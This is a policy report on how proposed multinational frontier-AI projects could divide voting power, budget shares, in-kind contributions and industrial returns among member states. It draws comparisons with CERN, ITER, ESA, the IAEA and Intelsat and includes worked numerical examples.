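# Votes, budget shares and withdrawal rights in joint international AI projects

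## The proposed joint AI projects and the organisations they draw on

A joint AI project is an organisation that several governments own and oversee and that trains frontier AI models, meaning models that perform at or near the best of their time. Researchers and think tanks have published designs for such projects since at least 2023. Most of the designs draw on older international bodies: CERN in particle physics, ITER in fusion energy, the European Space Agency (ESA), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the satellite organisation Intelsat. Governments in a joint AI project would have to agree, as the governments behind those bodies did, on who pays, who votes, and what happens when a member breaks the rules or leaves. Their product would also be much easier to steal than a particle accelerator. No such project is operating yet, although a group of European states launched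 something close to one in Paris on 2 December 2026.

Training is the long computation, on thousands of specialised chips, that produces a model. The result is a very large set of numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Deployment means putting the trained model into use, either inside the project or for outside customers. The host country is the member on whose territory the laboratory or the data centres stand. Hosting matters more in a joint AI project than in a joint physics project such as CERN. A government that seized CERN's tunnels would need thousands of visiting scientists to make any use of the machine, but a government that seized a data centre could get a working model, unless the members had locked the weights in some way.

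### Why states might build together

The usual case for pooling starts with the cost of training. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the leading training run of 2025 at about $480 million and projects $6.6 billion for 2028, assuming that the cost keeps multiplying by 2.4 every year. The cost of the computing cluster behind such a run is projected to rise from $3 billion to over $20 billion in the same period. The upward trend is fairly clear, but the amounts are much less certain. They are extrapolated from one xAI model and one xAI cluster, and Epoch AI, the research group that supplied the starting figures, warns about their reliability. One forecaster cited in the blueprint's notes expects clusters to cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2028.

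The cost of training is suited to sharing because it does not depend on how many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay by members of the same group on the OECD's AI site, likens training to writing a book and use to printing copies. Suppose ten states split a $6.6 billion run equally. Each pays $660 million, then runs as many copies as its population needs, in its own data centres and at its own expense. An eleventh member would reduce each share to $600 million, and the other ten would give up only some of their votes. But staying at the frontier takes repeated runs, experiments and failed attempts, and Abecassis and colleagues think no mid-sized country could sustain this alone without something like a wartime economy.

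Computing power is also very unevenly spread. According to the blueprint, the United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%. In October 2025, that was equivalent to 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other six G7 members combined. Pooling the six countries' existing capacity would therefore have given them about a fourteenth of the American total. Abecassis and colleagues are counting on new capacity, in particular five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. That date now looks optimistic because the EU did not open its call for the sites, by then seven, until 30 July 2026, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026). American companies also sell much of the necessary hardware, according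 to the blueprint's notes. A project of this kind would therefore make its members less dependent on American models, but they would still need American chips.

Abecassis and colleagues describe two bad options for countries without a frontier model. These countries can adopt American or Chinese systems and depend on a supplier that might copy their data, degrade the service or cut it off, or they can hold back and fall behind economically and militarily.

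A US cut-off of foreign access to advanced AI models, still hypothetical in 2025, happened in June 2026. According to *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026), Anthropic had extended access to Mythos, its most advanced model, to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. Less than two weeks later, the US government directed the company to end all foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, a more limited public version. It also barred OpenAI from releasing GPT-5.6 to the public. Washington later lifted both restrictions, so the damage was small, but no ally can now treat access as guaranteed.

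A separate argument, the fear that one country will control the result, leads to a different kind of project. The philosopher William MacAskill makes this argument in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially every economically useful task more cheaply than the people who do it now. MacAskill thinks that if one government alone controlled such a system and its successors, the result could be a world dictatorship. He considers a coalition of democracies safer for two reasons. Each member fears losing power to the others and so will insist on checks. And since few democratic leaders want authoritarian rule, the median leader of a group is less likely to want it than a single leader picked at random. A single project would also face less competition, which might let it slow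 down or pause for a few months at a dangerous moment.

MacAskill holds this view tentatively and lists its drawbacks. A project with many governments would be more bureaucratic, could fall behind its rivals, and would give more people access to the weights, which would then be harder to keep secret. A monopoly on AGI is also in tension with the wish to avoid concentrated power. The argument depends on the members' checks working, so the voting rules matter far more in this version of a joint project than in one meant only to save money.

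Many people doubt that mid-sized countries should build frontier models at all. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, February 2026) argues that these countries can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. In November, a United Nations scientific panel similarly told countries that they could also use existing systems or adapt openly available ones, and called the economy-wide productivity gains of frontier models uncertain (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Winter-Levy and colleagues count joint building as one strategy among several, but have more confidence in holding a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, which they expect to be useful in almost any future.

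The blueprint replies that open models' licences can restrict military or commercial use and, more important, that once open models become dangerous enough, security agencies in the countries that make them will probably press to stop their release. The June episode is decent evidence for this second point, though it involved closed models. By July, Leicht was arguing for joint building, and in an interview with Reed he estimated that this would cost a group of allied democracies roughly $500 billion over four years. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) recommends a middle course in which countries pool what needs scale and keep control of applications at home.

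### The five older organisations

CERN was founded in 1954 near Geneva. Its roughly 25 member states jointly fund particle accelerators that none of them would build alone, the largest of which is the Large Hadron Collider. Its convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. The publication rule is an awkward fit for AI, since a project that published its model weights would give up control over who uses them.

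ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States signed its founding agreement in 2006. They contribute mostly by making parts and shipping them to the site.

ESA, founded in 1975, develops rockets, satellites and scientific missions for 23 European member states. It designs programmes and pays companies to build the hardware. All members fund a common core, and each chooses which of the other programmes to join.

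The IAEA, based in Vienna since 1957, checks that states are not diverting nuclear material to weapons and helps its members use nuclear technology in power, medicine and farming. It does not build anything jointly with its members. People who call for an "IAEA for AI" therefore want an inspector of other people's AI, not a joint AI project. The IAEA's record is still useful for one question a joint project faces, which is what to do about a member that cheats.

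Intelsat created and owned the first global network of communications satellites. Eleven countries, led by the United States, started it in 1964 under interim agreements. A permanent treaty followed in 1973, and the organisation became a private company in 2001. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) argues that Intelsat is a better model for an AGI project than CERN or the Manhattan Project, on the grounds that people will use AGI mainly for commerce, as they used satellites, and less for science or war. Intelsat is also a case of the United States entering such an arrangement for a technology in which it was well ahead.

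### The main proposals

Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, in 2023. It has the most sweeping purpose of the five. MAGIC would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI, and its member states would enforce a ban on anyone else developing it. The aim is safety, and the signatories would share the benefits. Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis deliberately leave aside whether such a ban is politically feasible and which laws would enforce it.

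*Building CERN for AI*, published in early 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposes an institution for trustworthy general-purpose AI that would also restore Europe's competitiveness. The first members would be the countries of the EU and the European Economic Area, plus the UK, Switzerland and Canada. Other countries could join as partial members, with access only to the less sensitive work. The Centre prefers to set up the institution as a Joint Undertaking, a public-private body under EU law, because a new treaty organisation like CERN would take too long to create. It points out that the EU's supercomputing undertaking was operating ten months after it was proposed.

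Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes building on existing companies. One or more corporations would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments all over the world could buy their shares. The host government would regulate the company and promise not to nationalise it. Bostrom offers this as the alternative to a joint AI project, though governments would still have influence as shareholders and regulators. He argues that property law is older and sturdier than any new charter diplomats would write, and that investors in many countries would have a personal stake in defending it. The main weakness is that the protection depends largely on the host government keeping its promise, and that government is also the party most able to seize the company. Bostrom would add treaties, public pledges and data centres in several countries to discourage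 seizure.

Abecassis and colleagues published their blueprint in November 2025. Its 29 authors come from organisations including the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Mila institute in Montreal and the Paris Peace Forum. They wrote it for "bridge powers", countries with substantial AI talent, data and computing power but without the scale to stay at the frontier alone. This definition excludes the United States and China, but the blueprint does not list the countries that qualify. The proposed partnership would guarantee its members access to a frontier model and give them more influence in negotiations over AI rules.

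MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", from January 2026, puts the United States at the centre. The founders would be the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which matter to the chip supply chain. Taiwan is deliberately left out of the founding group to keep open the chance that China might join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, and the project would hire one or more companies to do the work. Non-members that stopped their own frontier training would still get cheap access and some equity. As with the early Intelsat, the treaty would be provisional, with a permanent settlement due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first.

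The blueprint and the Intelsat plan differ over the United States. For Abecassis and colleagues, American control over frontier AI is much of the problem. MacAskill accepts an American majority for everyday decisions in exchange for American membership, and tries to limit it on the few decisions that matter most. He argues that the United States could be persuaded to accept this arrangement by shared costs, foreign talent and secure chip supplies, along with threats to withhold chipmaking equipment or close markets. He admits that many of these threats look unlikely today, but expects them to become more credible as AGI gets near. One is that the other democracies might build their own "Airbus for AGI", so the bridge-power project could end up as leverage in negotiating the American-led one.

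Of the proposed designs, Forethought's has the most detailed voting scheme. Votes are in proportion to investment for most matters, while major decisions have a higher threshold that includes the agreement of most founders. Its main text contains no procedure for withdrawal. It relies on shutdown switches that every founder's leadership can use, and on encrypted model weights that the founders hold in parts, to protect against a founder that turns on the others. The Centre for Future Generations would give votes only to full members and suggests a supermajority for strategic decisions, but leaves the threshold to negotiation. It sets out penalties for misconduct that range from suspended voting rights to expulsion. It says little about withdrawal beyond pointing to CERN, whose members must commit for years before they may leave.

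In Bostrom's proposal, company law settles both voting and withdrawal, since votes come with shares and an owner can leave by selling them. His figures for votes per share are only illustrative. Abecassis and colleagues ask for quick decisions and an operational leadership with some independence, but otherwise leave voting and withdrawal to the founding members. The MAGIC paper argues mostly at the level of principle. The older organisations are therefore the main source on how withdrawal from a joint AI project would work.

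### Where things stand in late 2026

Most government action on frontier AI in 2026 concerned rules for the companies that build it, which is closer to the IAEA's work than to CERN's. At the G7 meeting in June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set AI rules, but nothing binding came of it, according to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing and possibly an international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. On 9 November six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) signed a declaration with ten AI companies and several civil society groups. The declaration, reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint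 declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), commits the signatories to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publishing the non-sensitive findings.

The EU describes its Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) as a "CERN for AI". Ursula von der Leyen promised a "CERN for AI" in July 2024 while seeking a second term as Commission president, and the Commission launched the RAISE pilot on 3 November 2025. The European Commission's *Commission launches 'Resource for AI Science in Europe'* (2025) presents it as a new virtual institute.

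The comparison with CERN is weak. As Science|Business pointed out, CERN is a place, while RAISE links existing facilities across Europe, and its core is a €107 million series of research grants. The Centre for Future Generations had estimated that a real CERN for AI would need about 300 times as much over three years. RAISE also has a different purpose. A Commission director told the launch conference that it would give a biologist in Copenhagen or a climate scientist in Warsaw access to large-scale AI. That may well be a better use of the money than a token attempt at a frontier model, but it does not give member states a shared model to govern.

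RAISE was still in its pilot phase in June 2026. The Commission was then recruiting scientific advisers, according to ERA Portal Austria's *Commission seeks experts for RAISE High-Level Academic Advisory Board* (2026). In October it began collecting in-kind contributions, such as computing time and access to models. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026) lists Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind among the first to pledge.

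The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) is a more serious candidate. The French presidency's announcement of 2 December, *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), calls it a public-private initiative for sovereign European AI research. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes a joint laboratory for frontier models with more than €1 billion in initial funding, due to start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026) adds that seven countries, including France, are taking part with the Commission's support. The laboratory would be open and non-profit, would study new designs such as models of the physical world, and would have 100 million hours of chip time a year. AI agents wrote the Le Fil IA article and nobody read it before publication, so its details deserve some caution.

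If the figure for chip time is right, it corresponds to about 11,400 chips running continuously. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer has 24,000, and each of the planned gigafactories would have at least 100,000. With 11,400 chips, EFAI could test new architectures, one of which might prove important, but it could not spend enough to match the largest American training runs.

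## How the budget is divided among members

EFAI begins with a little over €1 billion. The most detailed costing of a European project that could train frontier models is about thirty times that, and much of the equipment would need replacing after about four years. Member governments would have to agree on how much each pays, and the older organisations settled this in quite different ways.

CERN and ESA set members' contributions on a scale based on national income. Payments that every member owes under such a scale are called assessed contributions. ITER's members negotiated their shares and pay mostly through in-kind contributions, meaning parts and staff instead of money. From 1973, each Intelsat member's share of the investment followed its share of the satellite traffic. Bostrom proposes selling equity to anyone who wants to buy it, and under MacAskill's plan a founder's stake also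 depends on how much it invests.

Dividing an AI budget by use is awkward because somebody has to pay for the training run before anyone has used the model. Members would have to forecast their use and settle up afterwards. Use is a much better basis for dividing running costs, which arise only when someone runs the model. Raising the money by selling shares avoids an argument over a scale of contributions, but the shares may not sell.

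### CERN's income scale

Article VII of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) requires every member to help pay for building and running the laboratory. Every three years the council, in which all members sit, sets the scale of contributions by a two-thirds majority of all members. The scale is based on each country's average net national income over the latest three years with statistics. Net national income is what a country's residents earn in a year, minus the wear and tear on its buildings and machines. Each member's share is its average divided by the sum of all members' averages.

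In practice CERN recalculates the scale every year. According to CERN's *Scale of Contributions 2018* (2017), dues for 2018 were based on each member's average income from 2013 to 2015, converted into Swiss francs at each year's exchange rate. The council agreed on this method in December 2009 to make shares vary less from year to year.

CERN's *2011 Budget* (2010) still used the older formula, which gave members' incomes in 2007, 2008 and 2009 weights of −7/6, 2/6 and 11/6. This is equivalent to fitting a straight line through the three years and extending it to 2011. For Greece the line sloped upwards, so CERN charged the Greek government on an income of €172.6 billion, more than the country had earned in any of the three years. By 2013 the actual figure was €121.9 billion. A plain average of the three years would also have been too high, at €167 billion, but by less. This is a decent argument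 against charging members of AI projects on forecast income.

The shares of the five largest payers have moved slowly:

| Member | 2011 | 2018 | 2026 | Payment in 2026 (million Swiss francs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 19.44% | 20.55% | 20.44% | 251.9 |
| United Kingdom | 15.00% | 15.84% | 15.07% | 185.7 |
| France | 15.42% | 14.12% | 12.96% | 159.7 |
| Italy | 11.19% | 10.43% | 9.64% | 118.8 |
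| Spain | 8.82% | 7.04% | 7.01% | 86.4 |

CERN's *2026 annual contributions* lists a total of 1,232 million francs from 25 members. The five largest payers cover 65% of it, and Estonia, the smallest, pays 0.17%, or about 2 million francs. Small changes in a member's share can be worth millions of francs. Germany's share was 21.13% in CERN's *2024 annual contributions*, and the drop since then saves the country about 8.5 million francs a year.

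The council may also cap what any one member pays towards a programme. It can change a cap only if no member of that programme votes against the change, so a large payer can block changes to its cap. The council can reduce the dues of a member in special circumstances, in particular one with a low income per head.

A country that joins CERN late pays its regular dues plus a special contribution towards the capital spending the others have already made. CERN uses this money to lower the other members' dues, not to increase its budget. The council sets the amount by a two-thirds majority of all members. Under the *Financial Protocol Annexed to the Convention*, CERN also recalculates everyone's share from the start of the year in which a state joins and refunds any overpayment. Newcomers can phase in their dues. Romania paid 35% of its full share in 2011, as a candidate. In 2018, India, Pakistan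 and Turkey each paid 10% of full dues as associate members, which gave India a share of 1.09% instead of 10.93%. The partial membership that the Centre for Future Generations proposes for AI would need a similar discount.

### ITER's negotiated shares

ITER's shares have little to do with income. The negotiators first planned for the European Union, as host, to pay half the cost of construction and for each other member to pay a tenth. This worked with five other members, but when India became the sixth in December 2005, the shares added up to 110%. According to their final report, included in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006), the negotiators reduced all the shares in proportion, so that the EU pays 5/11 (about 45%) and the others 1/11 each (about 9%). The extra 10% of the original estimate became a reserve, split the same way, which the members can use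 if they all agree. If they use all of it, the EU pays exactly half of that estimate in total.

China, India and the United States pay equal shares of ITER's construction. The EU pays a large share, in effect in exchange for hosting the reactor. Once the reactor is running, the EU will pay 34% of the costs, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each.

ITER's members contribute more than 80% of its construction budget in kind. The negotiators divided the machine into about 90 packages and gave each a value in ITER units of account. A thousand of these units equal one million US dollars at January 1989 prices, and total construction came to 3,577.7 thousand units, or about $3.6 billion. The EU provides all the concrete buildings, valued at 323.5 thousand units. Six members supply the superconducting cable for the main ring of magnets, valued at 215 thousand units,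 and Japan receives a credit of 53.75 thousand for its quarter.

A member gets the agreed credit for a part, whatever it ends up costing, so it keeps any savings and pays for any overruns. Members therefore don't have to audit each other's factories or argue about exchange rates and wages. The organisation adjusts cash payments to 1989 prices before converting them into credit, so inflation doesn't earn members extra credit.

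The ITER negotiators also planned for some possible problems. A member that cannot deliver a part has to give the organisation enough money to have it made elsewhere, including the cost of taking over the contract. If the host's authorities change their own regulations after the first licence application and this makes construction significantly more expensive, the EU pays. When the organisation changes a design, it puts a value on the change and tries to balance the gains and losses within each member's account. The ITER agreement, in the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006* (2006), requires unanimity for any change in the overall cost-sharing.

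The cost of delay is harder to assign to any one member. One late or faulty component holds up the assembly of the rest, while every member keeps paying for the central staff. In July 2024 ITER's management proposed a new schedule, with research operations starting in 2034, and put the extra cost at about €5 billion. In October 2025 the European Court of Auditors estimated Europe's costs at €25.8 billion, €4.2 billion more than before, according to Feore (2026), in *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market*.

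The EU's original share of construction was worth $1.6 billion in 1989 dollars, perhaps $4 billion or a little more today. The auditors' total probably includes more than construction, so the two figures may not be directly comparable, but the gap is far too wide for the 10% reserve to have covered. Europe still officially pays 45%, but that is a share of the agreed values and gives little idea of what each government has spent.

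### Compulsory and optional programmes

According to ESA, all members fund its compulsory activities, which are the general budget and the space science programme, based on national income. The funding article of ESA's convention, reproduced by the Japanese space agency as JAXA's *Article XIII*, is similar to CERN's but sets a fixed ceiling of 25% on each member's share. Here too, new members make a special payment. ROSA's *Lege 262* (2011), the law that ratified Romania's accession, set the country's payment at €3.6 million, on top of €5.7 million in regular dues for 2011.

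Everything else is optional, including launchers, navigation, telecommunications and Earth observation. A member takes part in an optional programme unless it formally declares that it has no interest. Contributions again follow national income by default, with a ceiling of 25%. Each participant must pay at least a quarter of its percentage share of the compulsory budget, unless all the participants agree otherwise. A country that pays 16% of the compulsory budget therefore owes at least 4% of any optional programme it joins.

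Members' actual subscriptions are far from proportional to national income. At their meeting in Bremen in November 2025, according to ESA's *Subscription to optional programmes at the CM25* (2025), Germany subscribed €885 million to space exploration, Italy €835 million, France €342 million and the United Kingdom €157 million. Romania subscribed nothing. Germany and Italy each provided more than 25% of the total, which is allowed because the ceiling limits only what the scale can require of a member. The United Kingdom provided about 5%, compared with 15% at CERN.

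ESA's exploration programme was still €797 million short, about a fifth of its planned €3.77 billion. ESA sought €60 million for a much smaller programme, on commercial uses of Earth observation, and received €92.6 million. Optional funding seems to be a good way to learn what governments care about, but a less good way to fill a fixed budget. Compulsory funding is steadier. The ministers settled its level for 2026 to 2030 in a separate resolution, ESA reported, and science funding rose by €600 million to €3.787 billion, according to Space.com's *Europe passes record-breaking space budget while NASA hit with deep cuts*.

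ESA and CERN generally let only the members that pay for a programme vote on it. Under Article XI of ESA's convention, a member has no vote on matters that concern only a programme in which it takes no part. CERN has a similar rule, but a member may still vote if the matter directly affects a programme it has joined. All CERN members also vote on decisions that require unanimity or two-thirds of all members. When such a decision relates directly to a programme, the majority must also include two-thirds of the members paying for it.

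A joint AI project could copy much of this. It could make security, safety testing and the main model compulsory, and leave medical, military or language applications to whoever wants to pay for them. Making the training run itself optional looks much riskier. A space agency that is a fifth short of its budget can drop or delay a mission, but a training run with a fifth less money produces a weaker model, which might fall behind the frontier.

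The voting rule carries over less well to AI projects. It seems fair for decisions about budgets and schedules, since only the paying members lose money, but not for decisions about deployment, because a member that paid nothing towards a model could still suffer a cyberattack carried out with it. CERN's exception would not help that member, since it protects only a member's stake in other programmes.

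The IAEA also combines compulsory and voluntary contributions, but divides them differently. Its members must fund the regular budget, which covers inspections among other things, on a scale modelled on the United Nations' own. Technical help for members is funded largely by voluntary contributions. Members agree on a yearly target for this fund, and each gets a suggested share, but no one has to pay it. Most of the AI proposals promise cheap access for poorer countries outside the project. If a voluntary fund paid for that access, it would probably be the first thing cut in a bad budget year.

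### What the AI proposals would cost

European proposals most often start from a budget of €30 to €35 billion over three years. This figure comes from *CERN for AI*, an earlier Centre for Future Generations report by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues. Its itemised costs add up to €31.5 billion. The largest item is €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", each of which holds two AI chips and costs about €65,000. Buildings, cooling and power equipment cost €6.5 billion, and the connections between chips cost another €5 billion. Staff cost €4.5 billion, based on 3,000 people at an average of €500,000 a year. Energy costs €1.5 billion and other operations €1 billion.

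Two of the smaller items do not quite follow from the stated assumptions, which imply about €0.9 billion for energy and at least €5.6 billion for the connections. The two errors roughly cancel. A bigger problem is that Juijn and colleagues, writing in 2024, sized the project to match the leading companies by 2026, so a project that started buying now would need more computing power to match them.

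They put the cost of other proposals at €25 billion to €110 billion. Leicht estimates that a group of allied democracies would need $500 billion over four years, which is about ten times the Centre's estimate per year. The gap mostly reflects disagreement over what it takes to be at the frontier, which more careful costing can't settle. Even the Centre's figure of €10.5 billion a year is large for an international organisation. CERN's budget is roughly €1.3 billion, and Forrester (2026), in *ESA*, puts ESA's 2026 budget at €8.26 billion, only about two-thirds of which comes from its member states. Under CERN's current contribution scale, Germany would pay about €2.1 billion a year towards the AI project and Estonia about €18 million.

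In its 2025 blueprint, the Centre for Future Generations expects most of the early money to come from the EU budget, national governments and companies, with income from licensing the project's models and renting out spare computing power coming later. It also suggests that the countries hosting the data centres could finance their own infrastructure. Data centres make up €24.5 billion of the €31.5 billion total, so with five sites, each host would contribute nearly €5 billion and would have a good argument that it owns the machines on its soil.

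The three-year budget also ends before the project would have to pay to replace its AI chips, which the Centre says last four years on average. Replacing the chips and their connections every four years would cost about €4.5 billion a year at the same prices, more than three times CERN's annual budget, and would only maintain the project's existing computing capacity.

### Chips, power, data and staff as payment

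Some members would rather contribute in kind, as at ITER, and a country with cheap electricity or a half-built data centre has an obvious reason to. ITER can fix the value of contributions in advance because a concrete building is worth about the same to the project whether it is finished in 2014 or 2016, but the value of chips depends much more on when they are delivered.

Suppose a member promises 40,000 superchips and the treaty credits them at the 2024 price, for a total of €2.6 billion. If the chips arrive two years late, the member still gets full credit, even though newer chips may do the same work for much less by then. The member would gain by waiting for the price to fall. A better rule would credit computing capacity at the market price on the day of delivery, but finance ministries could not then tell in advance how many chips their share requires, and they tend to dislike that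 uncertainty.

When a member fails to deliver a part, ITER's remedy is to pay someone else to make it. This also depends on someone else being willing to sell, which is true for steel and most magnets. For the newest chips, a supplier's waiting list or an export ban could leave a project unable to buy them even if it had the money.

Electricity keeps its value, but its price differs from country to country. Juijn and colleagues assume €0.07 per kilowatt-hour, or roughly €290 million a year for a project of their size. A host with prices twice as high could claim twice the credit for the same power, unless the members agree on one price. Valuing staff is a similar problem. A government that lends the project a researcher on €120,000 a year would like a credit of €500,000, the average per person in their estimate. The project should agree only if it would have paid that much to hire the same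 person.

Data is probably the worst of the four forms of contribution. Large datasets rarely have a market price, their usefulness for a frontier model is hard to judge before training, and a government that contributes a copy still has the original. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that companies could supply data or staff to particular programmes in exchange for part of the intellectual property. This avoids having to set a price, and it seems safer than counting data towards a member's dues.

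How fast chips lose value also affects what a late joiner should pay. CERN's rule is based on past capital spending, while ESA's is based on the current value of the agency's assets. For a tunnel the difference may be modest. But suppose the members of an AI project buy everything at the start, chips and connections lose their value evenly over four years and buildings over twenty, and a new member with a 10% share joins after three years. A tenth of past spending is €2.45 billion, whereas a tenth of the remaining value is about €1 billion. CERN's council could ask for less than a full tenth, but it would be bargaining from a much higher starting point. The ESA rule looks clearly better here, although the members would still have to value the trained models, which could be worth more than all the hardware, or very little if a rival has just released something better.

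### A 25% cap with five members

ESA's 25% ceiling on a member's share seems to have little effect in a large organisation. At CERN it would not affect anyone, since the largest share is Germany's 20%. In a small project it can greatly change how the budget is divided.

Suppose five members, A to E, share an annual budget of €10.5 billion and have 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8% of their combined national income. No member may pay more than 25% of the budget, and the members below the cap cover any excess in proportion to their income. A's share drops from 40% to 25%, which leaves 15% of the budget for the others to cover. They have 60% of the income, so each of their shares would rise by a quarter. That would put B at 31.25%, so B also pays only 25%. C, D and E must then raise the remaining 50% of the budget with 35% of the income, so each pays 50/35, or about 1.43 times, its share of the income.

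| Member | Share of income | After first round | Final share | Yearly payment without cap | Yearly payment with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 25% | 25% | €4.20 billion | €2.63 billion |
| B | 25% | 31.25% | 25% | €2.63 billion | €2.63 billion |
| C | 15% | 18.75% | 21.4% | €1.58 billion | €2.25 billion |
| D | 12% | 15% | 17.1% | €1.26 billion | €1.80 billion |
| E | 8% | 10% | 11.4% | €0.84 billion | €1.20 billion |

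The cap saves A almost €1.6 billion a year, and the three smallest members pay the entire difference. Relative to income, E now pays about 2.3 times as much as A. If the amount above the cap were not redistributed, the project would collect only 85% of its budget, or €8.9 billion. A 35% cap would shift much less of the cost to the other members. A would pay 35%, and the others would each pay about 8% more than without a cap. In a project with four members, a 25% cap means that all must pay equal shares, whatever their incomes. With three members, a 25% cap makes it impossible to raise the full budget.

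The choice of cap matters most if the United States joins. It has about 60% of the combined income of the nine founders in MacAskill's plan, so a 25% cap would nearly double what the other eight pay. The cap would also undo the plan's main bargain, because votes follow investment and the United States would not have a majority if it paid only a quarter of the budget.

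## What members receive for their contribution

If a European AI project used CERN's contribution scale, Germany would pay about €2.1 billion a year. In return, the project could place contracts with German firms, give German users access to the model, let German researchers use the knowledge behind it, or pay Germany a share of the profit. ESA's members mostly get contracts, while ITER's members get both contracts and equal rights to use the project's inventions in fusion research. CERN's members pay for knowledge that CERN gives to everyone. Profit matters most in the AI proposals modelled on Intelsat or ordinary companies.

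### Contracts for national firms

ESA promises its members geographic return, which means that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays. The details are in an annex to ESA's convention, reproduced as JAXA's *Annex V*. ESA calculates a return coefficient for each member:

return coefficient = share of the value of all contracts ÷ share of all contributions

The ideal value is 1. Before dividing, ESA weights each contract by its technological interest, so a euro of routine construction can count for less than a euro of advanced electronics.

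Suppose a member pays 8% of all contributions and its firms win €280 million of the €4 billion in contracts that ESA awards. That is 7% of the contracts, so the unweighted coefficient is 7/8, or 0.875. If routine work counts at half its value, and makes up half of the firms' work and €1 billion of all contracts, the firms' weighted total is €210 million out of €3.5 billion, or 6%, and the coefficient drops to 0.75. This is below 0.8, the lowest limit the annex allows. The firms would need €14 million more in high-technology work to reach 0.8, or €70 million more to reach 1, all at the expense of firms in other countries.

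ESA formally reviews the coefficients every three years. If a member is below the limit, the Director General must propose a way to correct this within a year under the normal contracting rules. If that fails, the correction must take priority over those rules in the next proposals. The guarantee is therefore fairly strong, but it requires checks. ESA says it audits companies to check which country their work really belongs to. It also calculates the return for each programme separately, and a surplus in one cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

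European Spaceflight's *ESA Director General Reaffirms Geo-Return Policy as “Fundamental”* reports that ESA achieves a ratio of 0.9 to 0.95 for all members over five years. This can't be the ratio in the annex, which always averages exactly 1 when weighted by payments, because any share of the contracts that one member loses goes to others. The published figure probably compares euros received with euros paid, and ESA's running costs would account for some of the shortfall.

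The main argument for the rule is that governments would pay less without it. About 80% of members' contributions go to optional programmes, so a government that expects no work for its firms can subscribe less. SpaceNews made this point when ESA's council passed a first resolution on loosening the rule in 2024. An ESA director, Géraldine Naja, also credited the rule with building a strong supply chain in Europe. Governments watch their return figures. According to the UK government's *ESA Evaluation Synthesis Report*, the UK's space agency worked hard to raise the country's return, and succeeded.

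The best-known critic of ESA's geographic return rule is Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank. His 2024 report for the EU on European competitiveness recommended abolishing the rule in the short term, according to European Spaceflight's *EU Report Advocates for Scrapping ESA Geo-Return Policy*. The rule can prevent ESA from choosing the cheapest supplier, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Space industry* explains. It also splits up the work, because bidders have to choose partners partly by nationality. Critics often point to the delays of the Ariane 6 rocket. But CEPS's *Building a European competitive edge in space* (2026) traces slow procurement to the overlapping mandates of EU bodies, ESA and national agencies, so abolishing geographic return would probably fix only part of the problem.

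ESPI's *Directors Perspective September 2024* (2024) objects that Draghi had no plan for replacing the money that ESA's geographic-return rule brings in. ESPI, a space policy institute, estimates that more than half of Europe's industrial activity in space goes through ESA's funding mechanism. If the rule makes programmes 15% more expensive, it pays for itself as long as it leads governments to subscribe at least 15% more. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe ESA without the rule. *The European Space Context after ESA's 2025 Ministerial Council Meeting* (Aschbacher, 2025) reports that subscriptions rose by 31% to €22.3 billion in November 2025, with the rule still in place. This is weak evidence for the rule, because governments also had new security reasons to spend more on space.

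ESA is changing the rule gradually. In December 2024, a working group of governments, companies and ESA staff recommended keeping the rule but applying it to fewer, broader categories of spending. ESA says its revised contracting regulations took effect on 1 January 2025.

A larger change, which ESA has called both "fair return" and "fair contribution", would let companies form whatever team they liked, and governments would then adjust their payments to match where the work went. Suppose two countries each subscribe €250 million to a rocket programme, and the winning team does 70% of the work in the first country. Under the old rule, the team would have to move €100 million of work to the second country. Under the new one, the first country would pay €350 million and the second €150 million. Each country's share of the work would still match its share of the payments, and the team would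 stay intact, but neither finance ministry would know its bill until ESA had picked the winner.

ESA chose its European Launcher Challenge, a competition for new rocket companies, as the first trial of relaxed geographic-return rules. De Selding's *Placing new emphasis on competitiveness, ESA to relax GEO return rules* reported that the change was due to start in 2026, though some industry officials doubted that governments would accept it. Advanced Television expected satellite contracts to follow (*ESA introduces Fair Return structure*, 2024).

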